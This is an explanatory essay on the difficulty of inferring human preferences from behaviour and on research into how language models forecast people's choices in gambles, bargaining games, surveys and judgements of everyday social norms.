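Christiano points out that the usual way to improve a model, comparing its predictions with the data, gives no guidance here, because two models can predict the same move even if only one classifies it as a mistake. He also doubts that describing every way people fall short of their goals would be easier than describing human behaviour completely. If someone did find a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean when they ask for help.

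Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks such as driving to a destination, where people behave almost rationally. He doubts that these models would work for designing a city or running a company. An outsider can often tell that a driver has missed a turning, but may not be able to tell whether a mayor who builds a stadium instead of a hospital has made a mistake or has unusual priorities.

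### Adding assumptions by hand

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about a person's reward function or planner that observation alone cannot supply. In the tea example, one such assumption is that anyone who prefers a drink takes it. Only two of the eight planners fit this assumption, and they differ in what someone without a preference would take. That leaves six pairs of planner and preference. Three of them produce tea, and in two of those three the woman prefers tea. The chance that she prefers tea therefore rises from one in three to two in three.

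The assumption is also false for anyone who would enjoy coffee more but always takes the tea because it is nearer. An observer who made the assumption about such a person would have ruled out the truth before seeing any evidence.

A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a few obvious assumptions would be enough to infer preferences from behaviour. That morning he had picked up a knife in his kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which counts against the idea that he does the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong agreed that any particular explanation is easy to reject, but replied that so many others remain that ruling them all out would amount to writing the correct reward function by hand. The commenter thought the remaining errors might be tolerable. Neither had evidence to settle how many assumptions are enough.

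Existing methods already contain normative assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero as she learns. Knowing only this, an observer can identify the action she prefers in each situation, but not how she ranks the other actions. If the observer also assumes noisy rationality, it can bound the error in its estimate of her whole reward function.

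That further assumption is convenient partly because data can hardly contradict it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if a person has some chance of taking every action, some reward function will make the noisily rational model fit their behaviour, but that function need not be the person's own.

Learning the planner from examples doesn't remove the need for assumptions either. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses methods that learn how people act from cases in which their rewards are known. Shah and colleagues knew the true rewards in some of their mazes because they had written them. When the examples come from real people, someone first has to decide what those people wanted.

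*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the first, engineers label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the program learns the categories well enough to interpret psychology papers, fiction and Wikipedia, from which it learns the rest. In the second, biases and preferences are too tangled for a few examples to separate. When an irrelevant number makes someone pay more for chocolate, the effect looks formally much like a taste for chocolate, and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. The program would then make serious errors in cases the labels did not cover, and greater intelligence would not correct them.

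### Asking people what they want

The man in the television example says every morning that he would rather have gone to bed, but this does not establish what he wants. Under the theorem, a remark is another action, and his policy includes everything he would ever say. Someone who loves television might complain about it to get sympathy. Armstrong compares this to a dishonest politician, whose speeches nobody should take literally.

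Statements therefore help only if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say about their wants. This assumption is modest and often safe, but it is less reliable for people who misjudge themselves or want to please the questioner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their values.

Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Impatience affects the man's choice at eleven o'clock more than his opinion the next morning, so the gap between the choice and the opinion is a clue to his bias. But the observer still has to decide which of the two is closer to what the man wants. Someone who overeats and disapproves of it may be giving in to temptation, or may be repeating a rule about dieting that she doesn't really care about.

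Engineers who tune language models on people's comparisons of responses face the same problem, because they too have to assume how what people want leads to the preferences they state. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) test whether people can learn to express their preferences in the way engineers assume they do.

An observer could also run experiments. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers a person who repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs and tends to see losses as gains. An observer that cannot see the payoffs cannot distinguish this person from an unbiased one whose options have good payoffs, however long it watches. The paper argues that the observer needs to intervene, for instance by changing the options. Intervening helps when the observer already knows what the person is trying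 to get, but it cannot overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because a policy already includes how the person would respond to every possible experiment.

### How people read one another

People constantly infer what others want, often successfully, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions cannot all come from observation. For example, almost nobody concludes that a friend who knocks over a dresser while drunk planned to do it.

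A program could try to learn the same assumptions, but Armstrong warns that this may be circular, since it might need some human theory of mind before it could find the one in a human brain or a psychology textbook. His 2019 research agenda builds the assumptions in more explicitly. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the method is to collect a person's simple comparisons, such as "A is better than B", along with the picture of the world the person had in mind when making them, and combine them into a single utility function.

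There may be an easier way round the circularity. Since the theorem does not limit prediction, a program can in principle learn to predict how people would judge someone else's motives. Engineers could then have it rely on those judgements. Relying on them would still be a normative assumption, but a much shorter one than a complete list of human biases.

The program would also inherit people's disagreements about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's 1974 study of Allais's problem, in which many people's choices violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

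## Language models that predict how people gamble

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not limit how well an observer can forecast people's actions. Liu and colleagues asked five large language models from 2024 to predict how people choose between two gambles, a standard task in the psychology of decisions. The choices that the best models predicted followed the rule of maximising expected value far more closely than people's own choices did, even though the models had learned from an enormous written record of human behaviour.

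### Nearly ten thousand choices

The human data came from choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems that Joshua Peterson and colleagues described in 2021. A problem might offer a choice between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people answered each problem, and each person answered it five times. Peterson and colleagues found that simple machine-learning models trained on these choices could predict them well.

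Liu and colleagues used the 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and gave people feedback. For each problem, a prompt described two gambling machines and asked which one a person would choose. In one condition, the model had to answer A or B immediately. In the other, the prompt asked it to think step by step, so it wrote out its reasoning first.

The table shows how closely the forecasts correlated with people's choices and with the expected-value rule. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between people's choices and the rule was 0.48.

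| Model | With people, immediate answer | With people, after reasoning | With the rule, immediate answer | With the rule, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

The average squared errors that Liu and colleagues report are easier to interpret. If a forecast and the rule each give either A or B, the average squared error is the share of problems on which they disagree. After reasoning, GPT-4o's forecasts disagreed with the rule on about 3% of problems. For people, the reported figure is 26%, which is consistent with the correlation of 0.48 only if it refers to the majority's choice in each problem. The majority therefore chose the option with the higher expected value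 in about three-quarters of the problems, while GPT-4o forecast that option in almost all of them.

Reasoning also made the forecasts too extreme. In a check on 1,000 problems, the models gave the same answer every time they reasoned about the same problem, which amounts to forecasting that everyone will choose alike. With reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's answers correlated slightly better with people's choices, but its average squared error in predicting the share of people who chose each option rose from 0.137 to 0.160. The published figures imply that these shares typically differ from 50% by about 22 percentage points, so always answering "50%" would give an error of about 0.05.

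When the prompt asked what percentage of people would choose each machine, GPT-4 Turbo's error after reasoning fell to 0.120, still more than twice that of the constant forecast. The model's correlation with people's choices was about the same as before.

### Answers without written reasoning

When the models answered immediately, their forecasts matched both people's choices and the rule less well. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers. In the theory that fitted best, most forecasts used the stated probabilities, but a minority treated every outcome as equally likely.

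Suppose a person can choose between $10 for certain and a 5% chance of $100. The gamble's expected value is $5, so a person who follows the rule takes the $10. A forecaster who ignores the probabilities treats the gamble as an even chance of $100 or nothing, worth $50 on average, and predicts that the person will gamble.

Expected utility, in which each extra dollar can matter less than the last, fitted GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers much better than expected value did, so the answers reflected one real feature of human choice. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, also includes their tendency to give probabilities too much or too little weight, but this barely improved the fit. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts did not account for that tendency.

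### The fourfold pattern

That distortion helps explain the fourfold pattern, in which people's attitude to risk depends on whether they face a gain or a loss and how likely it is. The two options in each row below have the same expected value.

| Certain option | Gamble | Usual tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Win $5 | 5% chance of winning $100 | Gamble |
| Win $95 | 95% chance of winning $100 | Take the certain win |
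| Lose $5 | 5% chance of losing $100 | Accept the certain loss |
| Lose $95 | 95% chance of losing $100 | Gamble |

The first row is like buying a lottery ticket, and the third is like buying insurance. The popular choice of a sure 3,000 pounds in Kahneman and Tversky's survey is an example of the second row.

Prospect theory can produce all four tendencies by replacing each probability p with a decision weight w(p). A common formula is:

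w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. With γ = 0.6, a 5% chance has a weight of about 13% and a 95% chance a weight of about 78%. If value is the amount of money, a person with these weights treats a 5% chance of $100 as worth about $13 and prefers it to a certain $5. They treat a 95% chance of $100 as worth about $78, so they prefer a certain $95. The weights are the same for losses, but people prefer the smaller loss, so both preferences reverse.

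A forecaster who follows the expected-value rule misses this pattern. If the certain win in the first row rises to $6, the forecaster will predict that everyone takes it, but a person with the weights above still prefers the gamble.

### Forecasts for monkeys

Liu and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's forecasts depended on who was choosing. They described the person as a man or a woman in one of three age groups. For all six profiles, the forecasts GPT-4o made after reasoning had correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 with the rule and 0.53 to 0.55 with real people's choices.

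They then replaced the person with a monkey. The correlation with the rule fell to 0.87, and the correlation with people rose to 0.63. GPT-4o's forecasts for monkeys therefore predicted human behaviour better than its forecasts for humans did. This happened only when GPT-4o reasoned in writing before answering. When it answered immediately, its forecasts for monkeys matched people slightly less well than its forecasts for the human profiles.

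The monkey result suggests that GPT-4o could forecast less rational behaviour when the prompt gave it a reason to. It doesn't mean that GPT-4o had a good model of people and applied it to the wrong species. Its forecasts for humans were so close to the rule that departing from it somewhat more often was enough to improve them.

The original prompt stated that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to an instruction to use the expected-value rule. A prompt that only described the two machines might have produced different forecasts. The experiment is still informative, because an accurate forecaster would predict that people who want more money often choose gambles with a lower expected value.

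The payment scheme raises a separate doubt about using the rule as the standard of rationality. According to the prompt, people received 10% of their winnings as a bonus, but a loss gave them no bonus. Suppose one machine pays $10 for certain, and the other is equally likely to win or lose $50. The expected-value rule favours the first machine, since the second is worth nothing on average. But the second machine gives an average bonus of $2.50, compared with $1 for the first. For problems with possible losses, some choices that broke the rule may have been the best way to earn money.

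### Judging what people like from 47 choices

Liu and colleagues then tested inference, using an experiment that Alan Jern and colleagues published in 2017. Participants saw 47 choices between bags of differently coloured sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular colour. In a second version, the options were sets of electric shocks.

Suppose a rational observer watches someone choose between bags of sweets. Each colour is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to the chooser, the values in a bag add up, and the chooser is noisily rational with β = 1. Before seeing any choice, the observer puts the chance that black is worth 3 at 50%. That chance rises to 69% if the chooser takes one black sweet over one red sweet, or to 78% if she instead gives up a red and a brown sweet for the black one.

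With shocks, the order reverses. Suppose each shock is equally likely to be mild, worth −1, or severe, worth −3. If someone chooses one shock over another, the probability that the chosen shock is mild rises from 50% to 69%. If they choose it over a pair of others, the probability rises to only 57%, because most people would rather have one shock than two.

Jern and colleagues compared people's rankings with calculations of this kind. For sweets, the two best calculations each had a correlation of 0.98 with the human rankings. One used the estimated value of the target colour, and the other used the chance that it was the chooser's favourite. For shocks, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.93.

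GPT-4 Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of all 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had each model compare them two at a time, which takes 1,081 comparisons. They then ranked the choices by how many comparisons each won. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. Without written reasoning, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.51.

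The models' training data may have included the original experiment. Liu and colleagues argue that this would have helped little, because they shuffled the colours and the order of the options and asked for comparisons instead of a ranking.

### Why over-rational forecasts can look right

People often depart from rational rules when they choose between gambles, but they interpret other people's choices as if those people were rational. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models also expect people to be rational, and think this explains why simulated people can seem convincing even when real people would act differently. For example, a reader will find nothing odd about a simulated customer who compares two offers and takes the better one.

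The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. Liu and colleagues did not ask human judges whether the models' forecasts looked realistic. The sweets experiment also did not record what the choosers liked, so it can show that models and people draw the same conclusions, but not that those conclusions are wrong. Assuming that people are rational may work well for choices of sweets even if it fails for gambles.

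A 2006 study of gambles by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that people correctly predict whether others will avoid or seek risk but underestimate how strongly they will do so. Human forecasts are therefore also too close to the expected-value rule. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to forecast the choices in choices13k, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o's forecasts were better or worse than a person's.

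For shocks, GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's (0.87) than to either rational calculation (0.74 at most). If GPT-4o had simply treated people as rational, its ranking should have been closer to the calculations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may use some of the same shortcuts that people use to judge others.

### Two meanings of alignment

Developers often call a model aligned when it fits human preferences. Liu and colleagues argue that this combines two goals, matching how people expect others to act and matching how people do act. They recommend training a separate model for each. Only the model that simulates how people act should copy their habit of accepting a worse decision to save effort.

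The distinction matters when someone tests a policy on simulated people. Suppose a government wants to know how many workers will join an opt-in pension scheme. If simulated workers compare the costs and benefits perfectly, the forecast may be far too high, because real workers put off the paperwork. Officials who found the simulation believable would have no reason to question the forecast.

However, one model may be enough. An assistant can give sound advice about a gamble and also predict that most people will ignore it. To do both, it needs an accurate account of how people actually choose, which it keeps separate from its own standard for a good choice.

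Liu and colleagues offer two possible causes of the models' error, though they test neither. Editing removes mistakes and faulty reasoning from books and articles, so the training text may make people seem more rational than they are. Tuning on raters' preferences may also reward responses that fit what raters expect of people. Comparing base and post-trained models can help separate these causes.

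### Newer models choosing for themselves

Much of the research on newer models studies which gambles they choose when a prompt asks them to decide for themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. They sorted the models into reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, and conversational models, such as GPT-4.1.

The researchers used three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses. One pair offered a choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500. They also varied the order of the options, the explanation they asked for, and whether the prompt stated the probabilities or listed past payoffs. They asked each model the resulting 324 questions ten times.

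The choices of the three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the expected-value rule at 0.86 to 1, while those of the leading conversational models correlated with it at below 0.5. None of these models chose much like people. The highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for the conversational model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the reasoning models were further from people than the conversational ones.

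People's correlation with the rule was 0.14, compared with 0.48 in choices13k. Ge and colleagues think this is because they picked gambles where people tend to depart from the rule. Their figures therefore show how models behave on difficult cases rather than on a typical range of gambles.

The conversational models were less rational, but they did not reliably choose as people do. Their choices changed considerably, and more than people's did, when the same options appeared in a different order or as losses instead of gains. When the prompt listed past payoffs instead of probabilities, the conversational models chose more like people and followed the rule less closely. The leading reasoning models' choices changed less.

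Among versions of the same open model, those trained for mathematical reasoning followed the rule more closely than the conversational versions, so Ge and colleagues identify this training as the key difference. In the Olmo 3 family, the gap already appeared after the first stage of tuning, when a model imitates example answers, and later stages had no systematic effect.

Other studies agree only in part. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models with reasoning switched on are consistently more rational, though some almost never gambled when the researchers steered them towards fear. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that some models avoided risk more than people did, while others sought it more.

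Models' choices between products are even less orderly. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose between a standard product and a more expensive one. The prompts framed the purchase either as something enjoyable, such as a treat, or as a practical necessity. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the purchase was framed as enjoyable.

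People's choices shift in the same direction. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, this happens because a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and framing showed both changes. Written reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect of framing and sometimes increased it.

Reasoning can also make a model more like people. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others show red half the time. Players try some buttons and then guess which is the odd one out. People guessed correctly about 61% of the time, and perfect play would reach 67.8%. Longer reasoning improved the models' guesses and brought their use of evidence closer to people's. People play this game close to the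 best strategy, so a model becomes more like them as it becomes more rational. In gambles where people often depart from the rational choice, becoming more rational can make a model less like them.

None of these results shows how well a model forecasts other people's choices. A person can follow the expected-value rule and know that most people don't, and a language model could do the same. But in Liu and colleagues' study, the choices GPT-4o made for itself after reasoning had a correlation of 0.93 with the rule, almost the same as its forecasts of people had. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that newer reasoning models also forecast too much rationality, but only a test of their forecasts can settle the question.

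### Newer models forecasting people

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up. It tested 45 models on forecasting how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets, including choices13k. A score of 100 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means a forecast no better than assuming people split evenly among the answers.

Such a score can be worked out for Kahneman and Tversky's problem, in which 80% of respondents chose a sure 3,000 over a gamble. A forecast of an even split is off by 30 percentage points. A forecast that 65% will take the sure sum is off by 15, half as much, so it scores 50. A forecast that everyone will gamble, as the expected-value rule implies, is off by 80 points and scores −167. The benchmark instead divides by the average error of an even split across a whole dataset, which prevents extreme scores on questions where people are evenly divided.

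The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall. Models forecast opinions and self-descriptions better than choices, including those in the choices13k gambles. Hu and colleagues therefore confirm that models from 2025 still struggled to predict choices in these gambles. But the score measures only how far predictions were from people's answers, so it can't show whether the models still erred towards the expected-value rule.

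Reasoning before answering made little difference to the scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.8 to 39.5 and GPT-4.1's from 34.6 to 33.1, while two other models improved slightly. Hu and colleagues suspect that written reasoning makes forecasts too deliberate for people who rely on shortcuts. The scores are averages across all the datasets, so they don't isolate the effect on gambles.

*OmniSimulator* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts based on long records of what individual users did. Switching on reasoning gave Qwen3 models little or no consistent benefit and sometimes made their forecasts worse. In their reasoning, the models often wrote generic justifications instead of inferring the user's state of mind.

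Information about the person may help more. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) tested how well models including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 predicted individual people's choices. The models were more accurate when they received the person's earlier conversation as well as demographic details. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the prompt, and rose to 75% when a neutral prompt told the model only that it was a participant in a research study.

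## Chat models and conduct that people do not approve of

Liu and colleagues suspected that tuning on raters' preferences was one reason language models overestimate how rationally people will act, but they did not test it. Shapira and colleagues paired each of 120 base models with a post-trained version from the same developer and had both predict what people did in games that reward bluffing and invite revenge.

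### Ten thousand human decisions

In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and the other player accepts or refuses. The money loses value each round, and if they never agree, both get nothing. If the loss is 20% a round, $50 in the next round is worth $40 now, so a player who refuses $45 now to get $50 in the next round ends up $5 worse off, but someone who feels insulted may refuse anyway.

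In the persuasion game, a seller who may know whether a product is good sends a message to a buyer. The seller profits from every sale, so in a single round the buyer has no reason to believe the message. Over 20 rounds, the seller can build a reputation for honesty and then exploit it. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can walk away and trade with someone else.

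The matrix games are the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do it than if neither does. In the battle of the sexes, the players want to choose the same thing but disagree about which. People played each game for ten rounds.

To get a forecast, the researchers gave a model the rules and everything that had happened before the person's decision. They then read off the probability the model gave to each possible next word. If a model gives "accept" 54% and "reject" 36%, with 10% for everything else, its forecast is a 60% chance of acceptance. The model whose forecasts correlated more closely with people's decisions won the comparison.

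Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair of models if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid answers, or if both models' forecasts had correlations below 0.3. This left 235 of the 480 possible comparisons, and base models won 213 of them.

| Game | Human decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
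| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

Base models won by much larger margins in some games than in others. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation was typically 0.43 higher in negotiation and 0.36 higher in bargaining, but only 0.11 higher in the matrix games. Models from one developer also share data and methods, so the 235 comparisons are not independent, and 97 of them come from the Qwen family alone. The result is therefore less certain than it would be with 235 independent comparisons, though base models also won most comparisons in each of the other six large families.

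### Controls for the prompt

Post-trained models normally take input in a chat format, with special markers that separate the user's words from the model's, while base models take plain text. In the main comparison, each model got its usual format, so the format could have caused the difference. But base models still won five times as often as they lost when both models in a pair got plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both got the chat format, which the base models had never trained on.

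A post-trained model might also have answered for itself instead of predicting the person's decision. To check, Shapira and colleagues reworded the prompts for bargaining and negotiation. Base models won by 105 to 3 when the researchers asked the model to predict what a human would do, and by 100 to 6 when they assigned it a selfish role. Across the ten wordings that produced enough usable answers, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons, so better instructions seem unlikely to fix the post-trained models' predictions in these games.

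Four other wordings failed, mostly because base models stopped giving valid answers. When the researchers replaced a rigid template with looser wording, the probability that base models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. Base models are therefore hard to use for forecasting, even where they are more accurate.

All 120 pairs are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The companies behind the leading closed models don't release base versions of them, so outside researchers cannot repeat the test on them. The base models' advantage grew with size among the models tested, which gives some reason to expect it in larger models.

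The people in these games played against language models, or against moves that researchers had computed in advance with GPT-4. In the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, the website gave the opponent a name such as Alice and did not reveal that it was a program. In the matrix games, participants knew that they might face a program. People can play differently against machines, so the effect may be larger or smaller in games among people.

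### Decisions without a history

Post-trained models did better than base models in the first round, before the players had any history with each other. They won by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though the last two margins could be chance. From the second round onwards, base models won by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 in the same three games.

Shapira and colleagues then tested 71 pairs on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once. Post-trained models won in 57 of the pairs and led in all 12 types of game. They also won in 62 of 90 pairs on a test of 1,001 choices between lotteries, which involve no opponent.

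For the one-shot games, the researchers could compare every forecast with an equilibrium. People's choices correlated with equilibrium play at 0.62, compared with an average of 0.41 for post-trained models' forecasts and 0.28 for base models' forecasts. Tuning thus moved the forecasts closer to equilibrium, which was the right direction because people's choices were closer still. One-shot games are common in textbooks, and post-trained models may do well on them partly because tuning reinforces the textbook answers.

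Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning creates a "normative bias", which helps when people behave as a norm recommends and hurts when they don't. They use the term for two kinds of norm. Their evidence from one-shot games concerns equilibrium, a standard of rational choice. Their explanation for the longer games concerns norms of conduct, and is that raters approve of fairness and cooperation, but real players bluff and retaliate.

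The evidence for the claim about conduct is weaker. The win counts show that post-trained models forecast the longer games badly, but not that they erred by expecting people to be too nice. Post-training might instead have made the models worse at using a long record of moves. Shapira and colleagues do not settle which feature of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

### How tuning changes the probabilities

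Their proposed mechanism comes from the mathematics of tuning. Training rewards the model for responses that raters like and penalises it for moving away from the base model. If training reaches the best balance between the two, the result is:

P(response after tuning) ∝ P(response before tuning) × exp(r/β)

Here r is the reward for the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A higher β here makes reward matter less, which is the opposite of what β does in the noisily rational model.

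Suppose a base model assigns equal probability to a player accepting a low offer and rejecting it out of spite, and the reward for accepting is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds of accepting by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The probabilities change from 50% each to 88% for accepting and 12% for rejecting.

The formula has the same form as the one used for Diplodocus, the *Diplomacy* agent, but human writing replaces human moves and raters' approval replaces the expected score. In both cases, giving the reward more weight moves the result further from how the people who supplied the data wrote or played.

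The shift can still improve a forecast. If 90% of people accept an offer and the base model forecasts 70%, the same multiplication raises the forecast to about 95% and cuts the error from 20 percentage points to 5. But if people split evenly and the base model forecasts this correctly, tuning creates an error of 38 points.

Hu and colleagues found this pattern in 13 pairs of models on *SimBench*. Where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank almost linearly as people's answers became more varied, and it disappeared at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 on a two-answer question. On the most divisive questions, tuning made the forecasts worse.

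The results fit the formula but don't prove that it is the cause. Real tuning includes other stages and may stop short of the ideal balance, and Shapira and colleagues didn't measure the reward for accepting, lying or retaliating in their games. They do have a good argument against one simpler explanation. If tuning damaged a model's abilities in general, the tuned models should have lost on one-shot games and lotteries too.

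### Two results about gambles

Shapira and colleagues compared two versions of a model and found that the post-trained version forecast lottery choices better than the base version. Liu and colleagues compared models' forecasts with people's actual choices and found that the forecasts made people look far too rational when they gamble. Both findings can be true, because a post-trained model can beat its base version and still be far from matching people's choices.

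The two teams also obtained forecasts differently. Shapira and colleagues measured the probability the model gave each answer before it had written anything. In the nearest equivalent in Liu's study, models answered immediately, and their answers followed the expected-value rule less closely than people's own choices did. The excess rationality appeared when models wrote out their reasoning first. Tuning that moves a forecast towards the rule can therefore improve it if the forecast starts out less rational than people are.

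A larger study is harder to reconcile with the lottery result. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Post-trained models predicted these responses less accurately than base models did in every area of psychology, with the largest gaps in language and reasoning.

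The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But it has grown in newer models. In the Qwen family, the difference for instruction-tuned models rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models improved.

Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Shapira and colleagues used correlations, which can be high even when forecasts are too extreme. Binz and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each response, which heavily penalizes confident errors. Suppose 60%, 50% and 40% of people choose the first option in three lotteries, and a model forecasts 88%, 50% and 12%. Its forecasts correlate perfectly with the actual percentages, but its average penalty is 0.85, compared with 0.69 for forecasting 50% every time.

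Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, the response to which a post-trained model gave the highest probability would be correct at least as often as the base model's. Binz and colleagues found that it was correct less often.

The amount of history may also matter. Each transcript covers a whole session, so a model predicting someone's fortieth choice has the previous 39 as input. In that respect, the task is more like the later rounds of bargaining, where base models did clearly better, than like a lottery presented on its own.

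### Answering as a person and estimating a percentage

Researchers can also get a forecast from a model without reading off the probability of the next word. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared two such methods on 59 questions from an American survey about the economy. In the first, the model answered many times as an individual respondent, and the researchers counted the answers. In the second, the model directly estimated the percentage of people who would give each answer.

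The table shows the errors, averaged over the general public and six groups such as Democrats and Protestants. The error is the percentage of answers that would have to change for the forecast to match the survey.

| Model | Base, as individuals | Post-trained, as individuals | Base, stated percentages | Post-trained, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
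| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

Base models were much better at answering as individual respondents, while post-trained models were usually somewhat better at stating percentages. When post-trained models answered as individuals, their answers were too alike, and the differences between groups were roughly twice their real size. Base models shrank those differences to about 70% of their real size.

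Base models were still not good at the task. A forecast that people split evenly among the four possible answers would have an error of 27.1, about the same as theirs. The best result came from Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, whose stated percentages had an error of 14.2. Its developer has released no base version to compare it with.

The same may apply to bargaining. Post-trained models could contain better information about how often people reject low offers than their next-word probabilities show, and asking the models for a percentage might elicit it. Shapira and colleagues did not ask for percentages, and Grief-Albert and colleagues did not test games, where each decision depends on the moves before it.

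### Judging everyday norms

Post-trained models are very good at predicting what people consider acceptable. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

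The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating of each scenario. Its estimates were closer to the averages than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. When the researchers rounded its estimates to match the participants' whole-number scale, it still came closer than 553 of them. In a second test, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 closer than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 96.0%.

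The comparison favours the models because they estimated an average, while each participant gave a personal rating. A participant who doesn't mind eating on a bus, but knows that most people disapprove of it, counts as inaccurate for answering honestly. The researchers also averaged five estimates from each model, which removes some random error. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what their society thinks.

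Even the best models made some odd mistakes. GPT-4.5 estimated that people would rate waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, but they rated it 7.7. It estimated 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4. Different models tended to make errors on the same scenarios.

A model can estimate a norm well without being able to predict who will break it. Students may agree that using a phone in class is inappropriate and use their phones anyway. To predict how many will, a model needs to account for boredom, the chance of being caught and what the other students are doing, none of which the appropriateness ratings measure.

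Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that models are worse at predicting attitudes that most people disapprove of. *SimBench* includes questionnaires on Machiavellianism, the readiness to manipulate others for personal gain, and on belief in conspiracy theories. Even the best models often predict people's answers to these less accurately than a forecast that gives every option equal probability. But the models also predict poorly how funny people find jokes, so disapproval may not be the only cause.

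Older evidence on generosity supports the same conclusion. In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much of it to give to another. An earlier analysis of 616 such experiments found that people gave 28.3% of the money on average. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) reports that GPT-4 overestimated giving in 74 of 94 experiments. GPT-4 correctly predicted that the amounts would cluster around three values, but not how many people would choose each.

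### What happens after someone breaks a norm

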